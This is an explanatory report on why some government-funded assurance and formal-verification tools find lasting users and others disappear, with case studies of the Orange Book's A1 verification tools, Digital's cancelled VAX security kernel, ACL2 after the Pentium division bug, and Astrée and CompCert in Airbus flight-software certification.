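# Why some government-funded assurance tools are adopted and others disappear

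## Assurance tools, their funders, and what counts as adoption

An assurance tool is software that produces evidence that a system meets stated safety, security or correctness requirements. The system may be a program, a computer chip, an aircraft's flight controls or an AI model. Governments have paid researchers to build such tools for decades. Engineers now use a few of them routinely, but many others fell out of use once the grants stopped. The reasons matter to anyone who funds this research. They also matter to people who build alignment research tools, which test, explain or monitor whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, because governments have begun to fund some of those too.

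### What the tools do

Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number, so that both 5 and −5 give 5. The programmer tests it on 5, −5 and 0 and gets the right answer each time. But an ordinary integer on most computers occupies 32 bits and ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart that fits. Given that input, the function typically returns the same negative number. The function fails on only one input in about 4.3 billion, and a tester who does not already suspect the problem is unlikely to try that input.

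A proof begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Here the specification might be that, for every input, the result is at least zero and equals either the input or its negative. The tool then treats the input as an unknown, x. If x is zero or more, the function returns x and the specification holds. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is positive as long as it fits in 32 bits. It does not fit for one value, so the proof fails until the programmer repairs the code or rules that input out. Once the proof succeeds, it covers every permitted input. A computer could instead test all 4.3 billion values of a single input, but two inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

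Errors like this do turn up in code that many people rely on. In *Formal Methods*, an analysis of why industry has been slow to take up proof techniques, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) mention Timsort, a widely used sorting algorithm in which an attempt at proof exposed a fault. But a proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification. If the programmer had asked only for a result that is never negative, a function that always returns zero would have passed. Good specifications also take time. Huisman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of a project may go into writing requirements in mathematical form before anyone writes code, although the later phases then go faster.

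Formal methods are techniques that describe a system mathematically and prove or check properties of it. In a proof assistant, a person writes a proof with some help from the software, which checks every step. A model checker works through all the states that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach, and reports a route to any state that violates the specification. A static analyzer examines program code for faults without running it. Facebook runs one called Infer on its mobile apps to catch memory errors and other common bugs. A run-time monitor observes the system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when its behavior leaves the permitted range.

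The categories overlap, and many of the automatic tools look alike to a user. *Verification Tools, Exchange Formats, and Combination Approaches* (Beyer, 2023) gives the example of a short C program that asserts that two values are equal. The tool takes the program and returns "true" or "false," with supporting evidence in both cases. The problem is not a shortage of tools, since Beyer counted 76 such verifiers.

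### How a program begins and ends

Many of the tools with publicly documented histories came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which President Eisenhower founded in 1958 after Sputnik. Outside organizations do all of its research under contract (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019, *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*). A program starts when a program manager, typically a specialist from a university or a company, has an idea and persuades the agency's leadership to fund it. The manager answers a standard list of questions that George Heilmeier, a former director, drew up in the 1970s, including what midterm and final "exams" DARPA will use to judge success.

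DARPA then invites proposals and signs contracts with companies and universities, which it calls "performers." According to *The DARPA Model*, the volume that contains Cheney and Van Atta's chapter, it often pays several teams to try different approaches to the same problem. The teams build prototypes, and DARPA decides whether to keep funding them based on their progress against milestones. Programs commonly end with a demonstration.

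All of this is temporary by design. DARPA's *Our Research*, a notice attached to the agency's archive of finished programs, lists about 100 managers and roughly 250 programs, which last three to five years on average. The managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and DARPA (2016), an account of the agency's own working culture, describes staff badges with the expiration date printed on them. The agency considers this turnover a strength because newcomers bring fresh ideas and feel free to cut work that is making no progress.

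The same arrangement creates a timing problem for tools. "Transition" is the US defense term for moving a technology from a research program to users outside it, and DARPA makes the program manager chiefly responsible for it. Matt Hepburn, one of those managers, estimated in the 2016 account that transition can take five or ten years. That is longer than most programs last or most managers stay. When a program ends, DARPA moves its resources to other priorities, and the people who ran the program may not be available even to answer questions. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), a study DARPA commissioned from a policy institute, concluded that the agency had few effective ways to keep promoting a product after its program ended, especially once the manager had left.

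Work can continue past the deadline. DARPA sometimes starts a follow-on program when results are promising. A military service may also take over a technology as a "program of record" and pay for further development and deployment from its own budget. In both cases, someone must make a new decision to spend money.

### Why nobody is the natural payer for maintenance

Software that nobody maintains stops working as programming languages add features and operating systems drop old libraries. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) reports that many of the Java verification tools it covers looked like abandoned academic projects. Two of them, LOOP and JACK, were no longer accessible. Others could not handle recent versions of Java, and most were unexpectedly hard to install.

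Assurance tools need maintenance, but funding agencies, universities and academic developers each have a reason to leave it to someone else. Research agencies pay for new ideas. *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) states that such agencies do not traditionally fund ongoing maintenance and that projects often lapse when the key students graduate. The report came from a workshop for the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university research. Universities reward publications, and Huisman and colleagues observe that academics normally get no credit for the engineering that makes a tool robust. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024), by the developers of Mopsa, a static analyzer from French universities, concedes that maintenance is time-consuming and is not the main purpose of an academic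 job.

That leaves the prospective users, who generally want a finished product first. The usual measure of maturity is the technology readiness level, a NASA scale that runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Huisman and colleagues put typical research prototypes at levels 3 to 5 and the minimum for industrial use at level 8. For example, a prototype analyzer can ignore the paths a program takes after an error, but a tool for real code must handle them. Defense officials call the gap between research and industrial use the "valley of death." Citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that buyers may want more maturity than the research side is willing to fund. Open-source tools have a further difficulty because whoever pays for the upkeep also pays for every other user.

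Some teams sustain a tool over the long term with limited resources. *Is CADP an Applicable Formal Method?* (2021) describes one such tool, a verification toolbox developed by a small group of researchers who take care to preserve compatibility because users have invested effort in learning it. Depending on a few people is also a risk. Beyer's *Find, Use, and Conserve Tools for Formal Methods* (2024), slides for a talk in honor of the computer scientist Andreas Podelski, lists as an "open problem" that Podelski might some day stop coming to the university. Funders have started to respond. At a National Science Foundation meeting in August 2024, grantees asked for grants to keep software working and acknowledged a recently added funding track for that purpose (*2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC*, 2025).

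The number of tools lost this way is harder to establish. *Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification* (2024), a survey of tools that check one common kind of design diagram, found all but four apparently unavailable to the public. Most of the unavailable tools were prototypes that academics had built for one or a few papers. Catalogs of tools can disappear too. According to the written version of Beyer's talk, the last version of Yahoda, a website set up in 2002 to list verification tools, dates from 2011, and its server no longer responds.

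Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think*. They compared 18,247 scientific software projects with non-scientific projects of similar size and age, and found that the scientific ones had about an 8% lower risk of abandonment. Among the scientific projects, code that supported a particular publication lasted 3.9 years on average over a 15-year window, compared with 7.4 years for shared infrastructure. Computer science projects were the shortest-lived of any scientific field.

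This result conflicts with the surveys less than it first appears to. To enter the sample, a project needed more than 300 recorded changes, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity, which excludes most one-paper prototypes. The study also counted a project as abandoned after six months without a change, so it could misclassify a finished tool that still works, though cutoffs of up to two years left the findings much the same. Publicly funded research software does not seem bound to be abandoned in general, and the risk seems greatest for a prototype with few authors and nothing else built on it.

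### A scale of outcomes

Several outcomes lie between a published paper and daily use in industry, and "success" can refer to any of them. The following scale separates them.

| Step | Outcome | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published | A paper or report describes the tool |
| 2 | Downloadable | People outside the project can obtain it and get it to run |
| 3 | Used in a funded demonstration | The sponsor's contractors apply it to a realistic system |
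| 4 | Used by someone the sponsor does not pay | An outside user applies it repeatedly to its own work |
| 5 | Part of routine production | An organization runs it as a standing step in building or operating its systems |
| 6 | Still used after the first sponsor leaves | Use continues at a known date after the original funding ended |

Adoption begins at step 4 and means repeated use of a tool by people the research sponsor does not pay to use it. The sponsor's money can explain everything up to step 3. When a contractor runs a tool because the contract requires it, that is little evidence of whether the tool is worth using. A single trial by an outsider does not count as adoption either, because many engineers try a tool once and drop it.

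Tools need not reach the steps in order. A tool skips step 2 if a company runs it in production without ever releasing it. Step 6 measures durability, so a tool can reach it with a few loyal users and never become part of anyone's routine production. A tool counts as having disappeared if there is no public evidence of new releases or of users outside the original project. A tool can also remain between adoption and disappearance for years, with regular releases but no known outside users.

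AI may change how hard it is to get from step 2 to step 4. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026) note that setting up formal-methods tools has required expertise. They let AI agents such as Claude Code list the available tools and select the best-ranked one for a task. When an engineer's agent runs a verifier this way, it counts as use by the engineer, and the same question about who pays applies.

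"Transition" does not correspond to any one step. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) says the term is "not precisely defined" and places it roughly where technology development ends and product development begins. GAO reviewed 20 Pentagon programs meant to help technologies make this move, which reported an average transition rate of over 70%. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development, which may be no more than step 3. Most of the programs had also stopped tracking their projects at the handover, so they did not know what happened next. The 70% rate is also not a guide to research in general, because most of these programs chose technologies that were already fairly mature.

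### Problems of measurement

Most of the information about who uses a tool comes from people with a stake in the answer. Cheney and Van Atta remark that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that outsiders then write mostly about the programs it publicizes. DARPA's web page *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* is typical. It presents the agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program as its showcase and says that many formal-methods tools and techniques have moved to the military services "for further maturation and operational use." The page names no unit or weapon system that uses them, and the quoted sentence also calls for broader adoption. The page lists about a dozen open-source tools, which is good evidence for step 2 but doesn't support step 4. Vendors have similar motives when they publish customer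 stories, though a named customer's description of its own practice is considerably stronger evidence than a sponsor's summary.

Official counts are unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Richardson found documents for at least 124 unclassified DARPA transitions over forty years, across all kinds of technology, and left out about 20 more because they were classified. The study then traced 18 efforts that DARPA had begun in fiscal year 1991 and found that 12 had transitioned, a rate of 67%. Only half of those 12 had appeared in the study's earlier list for the 1990s. The closer search may have doubled the count, 1991 may have been an unusual year, or both may be true, since the rate fell to 56% without the programs meant to insert technology into existing systems or run industry consortia. GAO's later audit, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), did not try to calculate a rate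 because DARPA's definitions and tracking were too inconsistent.

Failures leave fewer records than successes, which makes causes hard to identify. In Richardson's study, nearly 90% of the successful products from the 1990s had reached at least readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had been demonstrated in realistic conditions. This doesn't establish that maturity helped them succeed, because Richardson had no matching figures for the products that failed, and most of those may have been equally mature.

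Secrecy hides some adoption. A military program may not reveal its tools, and a company may treat its verification process as a trade secret. A known user is therefore stronger evidence that a tool was adopted than the lack of one is that it wasn't, particularly for security tools.

Finally, a tool can disappear while its ideas stay in use or its developers continue their work. Richardson observed that by the time DARPA's long-term projects reach a fielded system, they have often passed through so many hands that nobody connects them with the agency. Dan Patt, a DARPA program manager, said of the communities that form around programs, "The project ends but the community has lasting value." A researcher may abandon a prototype, join a company and build a better tool on the same principles. On the scale above, the prototype has disappeared and the new tool is counted separately, even if the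 original grant paid for the idea behind it.

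## The Orange Book's verification tools and the cancelled VAX kernel

In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for verified software by writing mathematical proof into its standard for secure computers. It had funded research on such computers since the early 1970s. Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that policy then shifted toward evaluating commercial products. The standard was the Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The department circulated a final draft in 1983 and issued the definitive version in 1985. To earn the highest rating, A1, a company had to prove properties of its design with a verification tool from an official list. This rule gave companies a reason to use tools that government agencies had helped develop.

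### Military secrecy as a specification

Computer security became a military concern in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once, so a user with a low clearance might reach someone else's secrets. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Garrel Pottinger, a logician who had helped develop two verification systems, interviewed several of the people who shaped the field for their history of it. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 Air Force panel that found no existing system safe for holding data that some of its users were not cleared to see. The panel estimated that this wasted $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research program built around the "security kernel," a small piece of software that checks every request for data. If the kernel is correct, nobody has to trust the rest of the operating system.

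David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the Mitre Corporation with Air Force money, wrote the standard specification for such a kernel. Under their model, a program may not read data above its user's clearance ("no read up"), and it may not write to a file classified below the data it can read ("no write down"). The ban on writing down defends against Trojan horses. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a text editor that a spy has altered. The editor is allowed to read a secret report, but without the ban it could also copy the report into an unclassified file for the spy to collect.

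Bell and LaPadula concluded that security in this sense is inductive. If the system starts in a secure state and no operation takes it from a secure state to an insecure one, then every state it reaches is secure. An evaluator could therefore check the operations one at a time instead of trying to imagine every attack.

That conclusion depends on the definition of a secure state. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z," which responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest classification. Only one level remains, so nobody can read up or write down. According to McLean, the theorem holds for System Z even though the system protects nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether System Z refuted the model.

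The government also had to decide who would judge the products. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who launched its Computer Security Initiative in 1978, wanted companies to build trusted systems in their normal product lines and a public agency to evaluate them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was the natural candidate, but it was used to giving contractors detailed secret instructions, so Walker proposed a center in the Commerce Department instead. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent this, and the center ultimately went to the NSA.

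### What the top class required

The Orange Book sorted systems into seven classes, and each one added to the requirements of the class below.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection or none |
| C1, C2 | Users decide who may read their files; C2 adds audit records |
| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | The developer documents a formal model of the security policy |
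| B3 | The developer gives a convincing argument that the specification agrees with the model |
| A1 | The developer proves that agreement with an endorsed verification tool |

An A1 system had essentially the same security functions as a B3 system but needed stronger evidence that its design was secure. The developer began with a formal security model, usually Bell and LaPadula's, and then wrote a formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation does. The developer used the tool to show that the specification was consistent with the model, and also had to analyze covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the model does not cover.

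A file lock can serve as a covert channel. Most systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. If a top-secret program and an uncleared program share an unclassified file, the top-secret program can read the file to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0. The uncleared program tries to write to the file and learns the digit from whether the system refuses. Neither program has read a file above its clearance or written to one below it. Designers in the 1970s found that they could not eliminate such channels without slowing the machine for legitimate users, so they tried to make the channels too slow to be useful.

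Even at A1, the proof had to cover only the design, not whether the running code matched the specification. Officials had expected to add a class A2 that required code proofs, but never did because proving code took too much labor. One of the few early projects completed was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of it per working day, and the whole field had fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, verifying the 10,000-line kernel of the first A1 system would have taken roughly 7 to 20 person-years.

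Researchers disagreed about whether a proof of the design alone was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had written one of the leading theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" to have one team write the code and another write the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a California research institute, answered that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be three or four versions further on. He thought design proofs were useful sooner because they exposed flaws in the design.

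Experience at the System Development Corporation, a defense software company, partly supported each view. In its early projects, the programmers changed the code without updating the design documents, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their specification from the code. On a later project, Blacker, the mathematicians checked the programmers' design documents and code and found problems early. Clark Weissman of the company, who described this to MacKenzie and Pottinger, credited the hours the mathematicians spent reading. The benefit may therefore have come as much from careful review as from the proofs.

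### Three endorsed tools and their users

The NSA's center endorsed three sets of tools. Donald Good's group at the University of Texas at Austin built Gypsy, which could verify code as well as designs. SRI built the Hierarchical Development Methodology, in which designers describe a system as layers of modules and show that each layer correctly implements the one above. The System Development Corporation built the Formal Development Methodology.

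None of the tools was easy to use. SRI had applied its methods to an entire operating system, the "Provably Secure Operating System" (PSOS), whose formal specification filled 400 pages. After seven years, the team's report suggested that the initials might better stand for "potentially secure." Honeywell used endorsed tools on its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), the first system to reach A1. A 1985 account of that work called the tools "often very slow, difficult to use," and said that engineers had to analyze many parts by hand.

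Endorsement also created problems for tool developers. The center used the Multics operating system, so developers had to convert their tools to run on it while engineers elsewhere were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsed tools also fell under export controls. Walker, who had made verification the main technology investment of the Pentagon's program, complained of the NSA that "without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it." Guidance for the tools also came late. NIST's catalog entry for the 1985 Orange Book dates the companion volume, *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems*, to April 1989, four years after SCOMP received its rating.

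Few products reached A1. SCOMP did in 1985, and Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, did in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Gemini Computers and Boeing also had products that earned the rating, bringing the total to at least four. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell had evidently used the verification tools to earn the rating, so it stopped its formal work and aimed for B3 when A1 no longer seemed worth the money.

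### Digital's VAX kernel

The most ambitious commercial attempt came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker whose VAX machines were widely used. Digital conceived the project in 1981, completed a favorable feasibility study in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984.

*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a virtual-machine monitor, software that makes one physical computer behave like several. Each virtual VAX could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, with its existing applications. The kernel ran underneath, kept the virtual machines apart and controlled what they could share. Customers could therefore get a secure system without replacing their software, and Digital would not have to prove anything about VMS.

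The kernel was still large, with almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal top-level specification, which the team never finished, would have run to more than 12,000 lines. To keep out saboteurs, Digital put the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and left it off the company network. Full field testing outside the company began in late 1989. The developers called the test "highly successful" and believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 without bringing it to market.

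Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was "a better business decision than shipping the product." By 1989 the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The team had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect computers in a building, to finish sooner, and potential customers objected. Many users had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to fix the technical problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012), which Lipner wrote with Trent Jaeger and Mary Ellen Zurko, another of the kernel's developers, discusses both the reasons for the cancellation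 and the technical merits of the design, such as its layering.

MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute Digital's difficulties to a vicious circle in the whole market. Proof and evaluation took years, so a highly rated product arrived late and cost more than its ordinary competitors. Buyers chose the cheaper, newer alternatives. Low sales then raised the cost of each unit, which drove away more buyers. Government customers also chose the alternatives. A Honeywell interviewee recalled requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened.

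The two explanations are compatible but imply different remedies. If the main problem was an old machine without Ethernet, a faster team might have succeeded. Lipner had inside knowledge of the project but was also defending his own decision, and some colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Honeywell's experience favors the broader explanation, because SCOMP had its rating four years before Digital's field test and still hardly sold. That is only one comparison, though, and the testimony about fickle government buyers comes from a vendor with reason to blame its customers.

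The Orange Book graded products by class, but in practice agencies could buy products in lower classes. Aviation regulators have more leverage because an airliner cannot carry passengers until they approve it. The grades also attracted few buyers outside the military. Banks cared more about unauthorized changes to data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances. Class C was enough for most civilian users. The classes were also explicitly meant for stand-alone computers, as Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, while customers were connecting theirs into networks.

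European governments objected that the Orange Book tied strong evidence to elaborate security functions. A company could not get a high rating for a simple device with a thorough proof, although simple devices were the easiest to verify. The international Common Criteria largely separated the two in the 1990s. In the United States the decline continued. Meushaw and Simard recall in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that the NSA's senior advisory board warned in 1999 of a serious and growing problem in protecting the government's most sensitive systems, although the center's efforts had by then produced numerous high-assurance platforms.

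### What survived, and the Intel division bug

Gypsy and the Formal Development Methodology seem to have disappeared, with no current releases or known users. SRI developed two successors to the Hierarchical Development Methodology, first EHDM and then, in the early 1990s, PVS, a proof assistant that researchers still use.

The most successful descendant was ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, which SRI had used to automate its proofs. Agencies that wanted secure computers supported that early work with a series of grants. Boyer and Moore began ACL2 in 1989, after moving to the University of Texas, and Moore and Matt Kaufmann developed it further. The Orange Book contributed little to ACL2's success. Boyer and Moore had started on their prover in Edinburgh in the early 1970s, before the standard existed, and were among the standard's sharpest critics. Security money helped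 sustain the research, but demand from chip makers made ACL2 an industrial tool.

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. The chip looked up digits of each quotient in a table, and five entries were missing. Most divisions did not use those entries, so ordinary testing had missed the fault. *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, an article from the consulting firm Booz Allen, puts the cost of the recall at about $475 million and says that formal methods increasingly became a valued part of engineering as a result. In 1995 Moore, Kaufmann and Tom Lynch, an engineer at Intel's competitor AMD, used ACL2 to prove that the division program in AMD's K5 processor was correct. AMD later verified other arithmetic circuits with ACL2, and another chip designer, Centaur Technology, eventually made such proofs a regular part of its work.

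Chip makers learned from the bug that they would pay for their own mistakes. Under the Orange Book, the vendor paid for the proof, but the government would suffer most of the harm if secrets leaked. Intel had to replace the faulty chips it had sold. AMD had not made the error, but it could compare the price of a few months' proof work with that of a recall. A chip is also much harder to repair after sale than software, so finding its faults early is more valuable.

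Division was also better suited to proof. The correct answer is the exact quotient rounded by a published rule, and engineers agree on what that means, while security specialists argued over Bell and LaPadula's model. A division circuit is small compared with an operating system, and a company that learns to verify one such circuit can reuse much of the work on its next chip. AMD's engineers could use the result as soon as the proof was finished, without an outside evaluation, whereas Blacker's developers waited five years for a rating.

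The bug was probably not the only cause. Booz Allen sells technical services of this kind, and its article's only evidence for the causal claim is the order of events. The article also says that better solvers, the programs that search for proofs automatically, followed soon afterward. Chip makers therefore had a stronger reason to use proof at about the time it became easier, so the two effects are hard to separate.

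## Astrée and CompCert in aircraft certification

Aircraft makers, like chip makers after the Pentium bug, could use proof to cut a cost they already bore. Aviation regulators require evidence for an airliner's software, and producing it is expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

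Two tools from French public research found users in this market. Astrée is a static analyzer that proves that C programs are free of certain errors. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on it in November 2001, with support from the national research center CNRS and later from INRIA, the national computer science institute (École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*). CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the code's behavior. Xavier Leroy's project to build it officially started in 2005 with money from INRIA and the French research agency ANR, according to Wikipedia's *CompCert*.

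### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. The rules of C already define most of these errors, so nobody has to write a separate specification. Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyzer computes a simplified description of all the values each variable could have, without running the program on particular inputs. The simplest such description is an interval.

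Suppose a program has an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and a counter i that starts at 0. While i is below 10, the program writes to element i and then adds 1 to i.

1. Before the loop, i lies in the interval [0, 0].
2. After one pass i is 1, so at the top of the loop it may be anything in [0, 1]. Another pass gives [0, 2].
3. Continuing like this would take too long for a loop with millions of passes. Because the upper limit keeps rising, the analyzer replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. The interval is now [0, ∞].
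4. The program writes to the array only when i is below 10, so at that point the interval shrinks to [0, 9]. Every write is within bounds.
5. Adding 1 gives [1, 10]. Together with the starting value, that makes [0, 10], which lies inside [0, ∞]. The analysis has therefore covered every possible pass, and the analyzer can keep the tighter interval.

The computed range always includes every value that can occur, so the analysis does not miss errors of the kinds it covers. But the range may also include values that can never occur, and these produce false alarms. *Astrée* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007), a paper by two Airbus engineers, gives an example from a program that reads runs of consecutive entries from a table. Each run starts between positions 0 and 1,117 and has 2 to 342 entries. Based on these ranges alone, the longest run could start at the last position and reach position 1,458, although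 the valid data end at 1,118. The long runs all start early enough to fit, but the ranges do not record which length goes with which starting point.

Airbus wanted proof that no run-time error could occur, so its engineers had to investigate every alarm, whereas someone who only wants to find bugs can ignore doubtful ones. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) estimates that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines of code would mean several person-years of manual work. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analyzers typically raised false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. At those rates, an analyzer would create more work than it saved.

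### Tuning the analyzer to Airbus's code

The researchers reduced the alarms by specializing in one family of programs. Control engineers specify these programs as block diagrams, and another tool generates most of the C code. Each program repeats a fixed cycle in which it reads its inputs, computes new values, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The code never requests extra memory while running and makes little use of pointers, which often cause difficulty in C. But it has long chains of arithmetic on rounded numbers and thousands of variables that stay in memory throughout.

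Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that the analyzer's alarms were false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision. Sometimes they could fix the problem by changing how the analyzer handled an operation. In other cases they had to add a new kind of description, such as the "octagon," which sets limits on the sum or difference of two variables. A single repair often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because one imprecise value affects every later calculation that uses it.

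Airbus's own engineers did the final tuning for each program. Delmas and Souyris began with 467 alarms on a program of about 200,000 lines. They found that one frequently used piece of code made the computed ranges grow far too large, and no available setting would prevent it. The Astrée team supplied a new version that could widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then marked an interpolation function so that the analyzer would treat each table position separately, which left 11. At least one of these was genuine. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the readings could change between the check and the division. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

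Astrée also coped with larger programs, including one of 380,000 lines described in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*.

| Program | Lines of C | Time for one analysis | Alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control program, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min, or 40 min when reusing earlier results | 1,200 before tuning, 11 after | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Airbus A340 primary flight control, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
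| Two fly-by-wire programs | 70,000 and 380,000 | 1 h and 10 h 30 min | 0 | *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* |
| Airbus control program, 2007 | About 200,000 | About 6 h | 467 before tuning, 0 after | Delmas and Souyris |

The tool's developers or its first customer reported all of these results. Airbus also acted on them and was using Astrée on the A380's flight-control software by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

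### How certification gives a tool monetary value

DO-178B, the aviation industry's software standard from 1992, sorts software into levels from A, the most critical, to E. For each level it lists objectives that the developer must meet, traditionally through reviews, analyses and tests. A developer gets certification credit for using a tool when the certification authority accepts the tool's output in place of evidence it would otherwise require. This saves the developer the cost of producing that evidence.

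The company must usually qualify the tool first, which means showing that it can be trusted for that purpose. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) explains that DO-178B separates development tools, such as code generators, which can put errors into the aircraft, from verification tools, which can only miss them. Formal-methods tools are verification tools, and in practice the company qualifies them by running them on representative cases and checking the results. This can still be a burden, because a new computer or different options may require the company to qualify the tool again.

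Airbus used a proof tool called Caveat to replace some of its unit tests, which run one small function at a time on chosen inputs. In the replacement method, called "unit proof," an engineer writes the function's requirements as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs. Once the C code is written, Caveat tries to prove that the code meets these conditions for every permitted input, and an engineer works through any proof it cannot finish. Airbus began using this method in 2002 and applied it to parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

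The authorities had to accept a different argument for completeness, because a proof doesn't execute the code. Testers measure how much of the code their tests have executed, which can expose missing requirements or code that serves no purpose. Airbus instead had to show that its requirements covered all the function's behavior, and reviewers searched by hand for code that could never run.

Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus certification specialist, report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing even with these extra steps, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They give no hours or costs for Airbus, but they do give figures for another French manufacturer, Dassault Aviation. Dassault used static analysis and proof to check how flight-control software handled abnormal inputs, which its engineers had previously done by hand. The analysis took about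 a person-month to set up and saved about a person-month on each release, so the company gained nothing until the second release.

By 2018 Airbus was building a development process around such tools. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues estimated in *Formalise to automate* that unit proof could cover about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied hints about loops. They were "very confident" of a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification, but had no definite measurements and had not met the company's target of cutting costs by 75%. Three of the six authors worked for Airbus.

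Airbus adopted formal proof before the certification rules changed. DO-178B treated formal methods only as an "alternative method," which Airbus had to negotiate with the authorities. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Airbus's experience among the likely reasons for the 2005 decision to form a group on formal methods. The revised standard, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011. Its supplement DO-333 allows formal verification to replace some tests. The supplement therefore cannot explain why Airbus began using proof, but it probably made it easier for other companies to do so.

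Astrée seems to have succeeded at Airbus without earning this kind of credit. Brahmi and colleagues name three analyzers that did earn it, for bounding memory use, bounding execution time and checking data flow. They say Airbus used Astrée "prior to certification." Astrée was still useful there because it confirmed assumptions behind the unit proofs, such as the absence of arithmetic overflow. Before Astrée, Airbus had addressed run-time errors through coding rules, tests and manual reviews.

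### What CompCert proves, and what it saves

A proof about C code applies to the software running on the aircraft only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Ordinary compilers sometimes produce wrong machine code without warning. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines a verified compiler as one that either reports an error or produces code that preserves the meaning of the source. This definition does not guarantee that the compiler is useful, since one that rejected every program would satisfy it.

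CompCert translates a program in 20 passes, through a series of intermediate languages. For each verified pass, its developers proved that every step of the output program corresponds to behavior that the input program allows. They combined these results into one theorem about the whole translation. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, put the proof at 100,000 lines and six person-years. CompCert does not repair mistakes in the source program. If a C program writes past the end of an array, C does not define what happens next, so CompCert's guarantee no longer applies. The proof also extends only to assembly code, a readable form of machine code, so a separate tool checks the final conversion to machine code.

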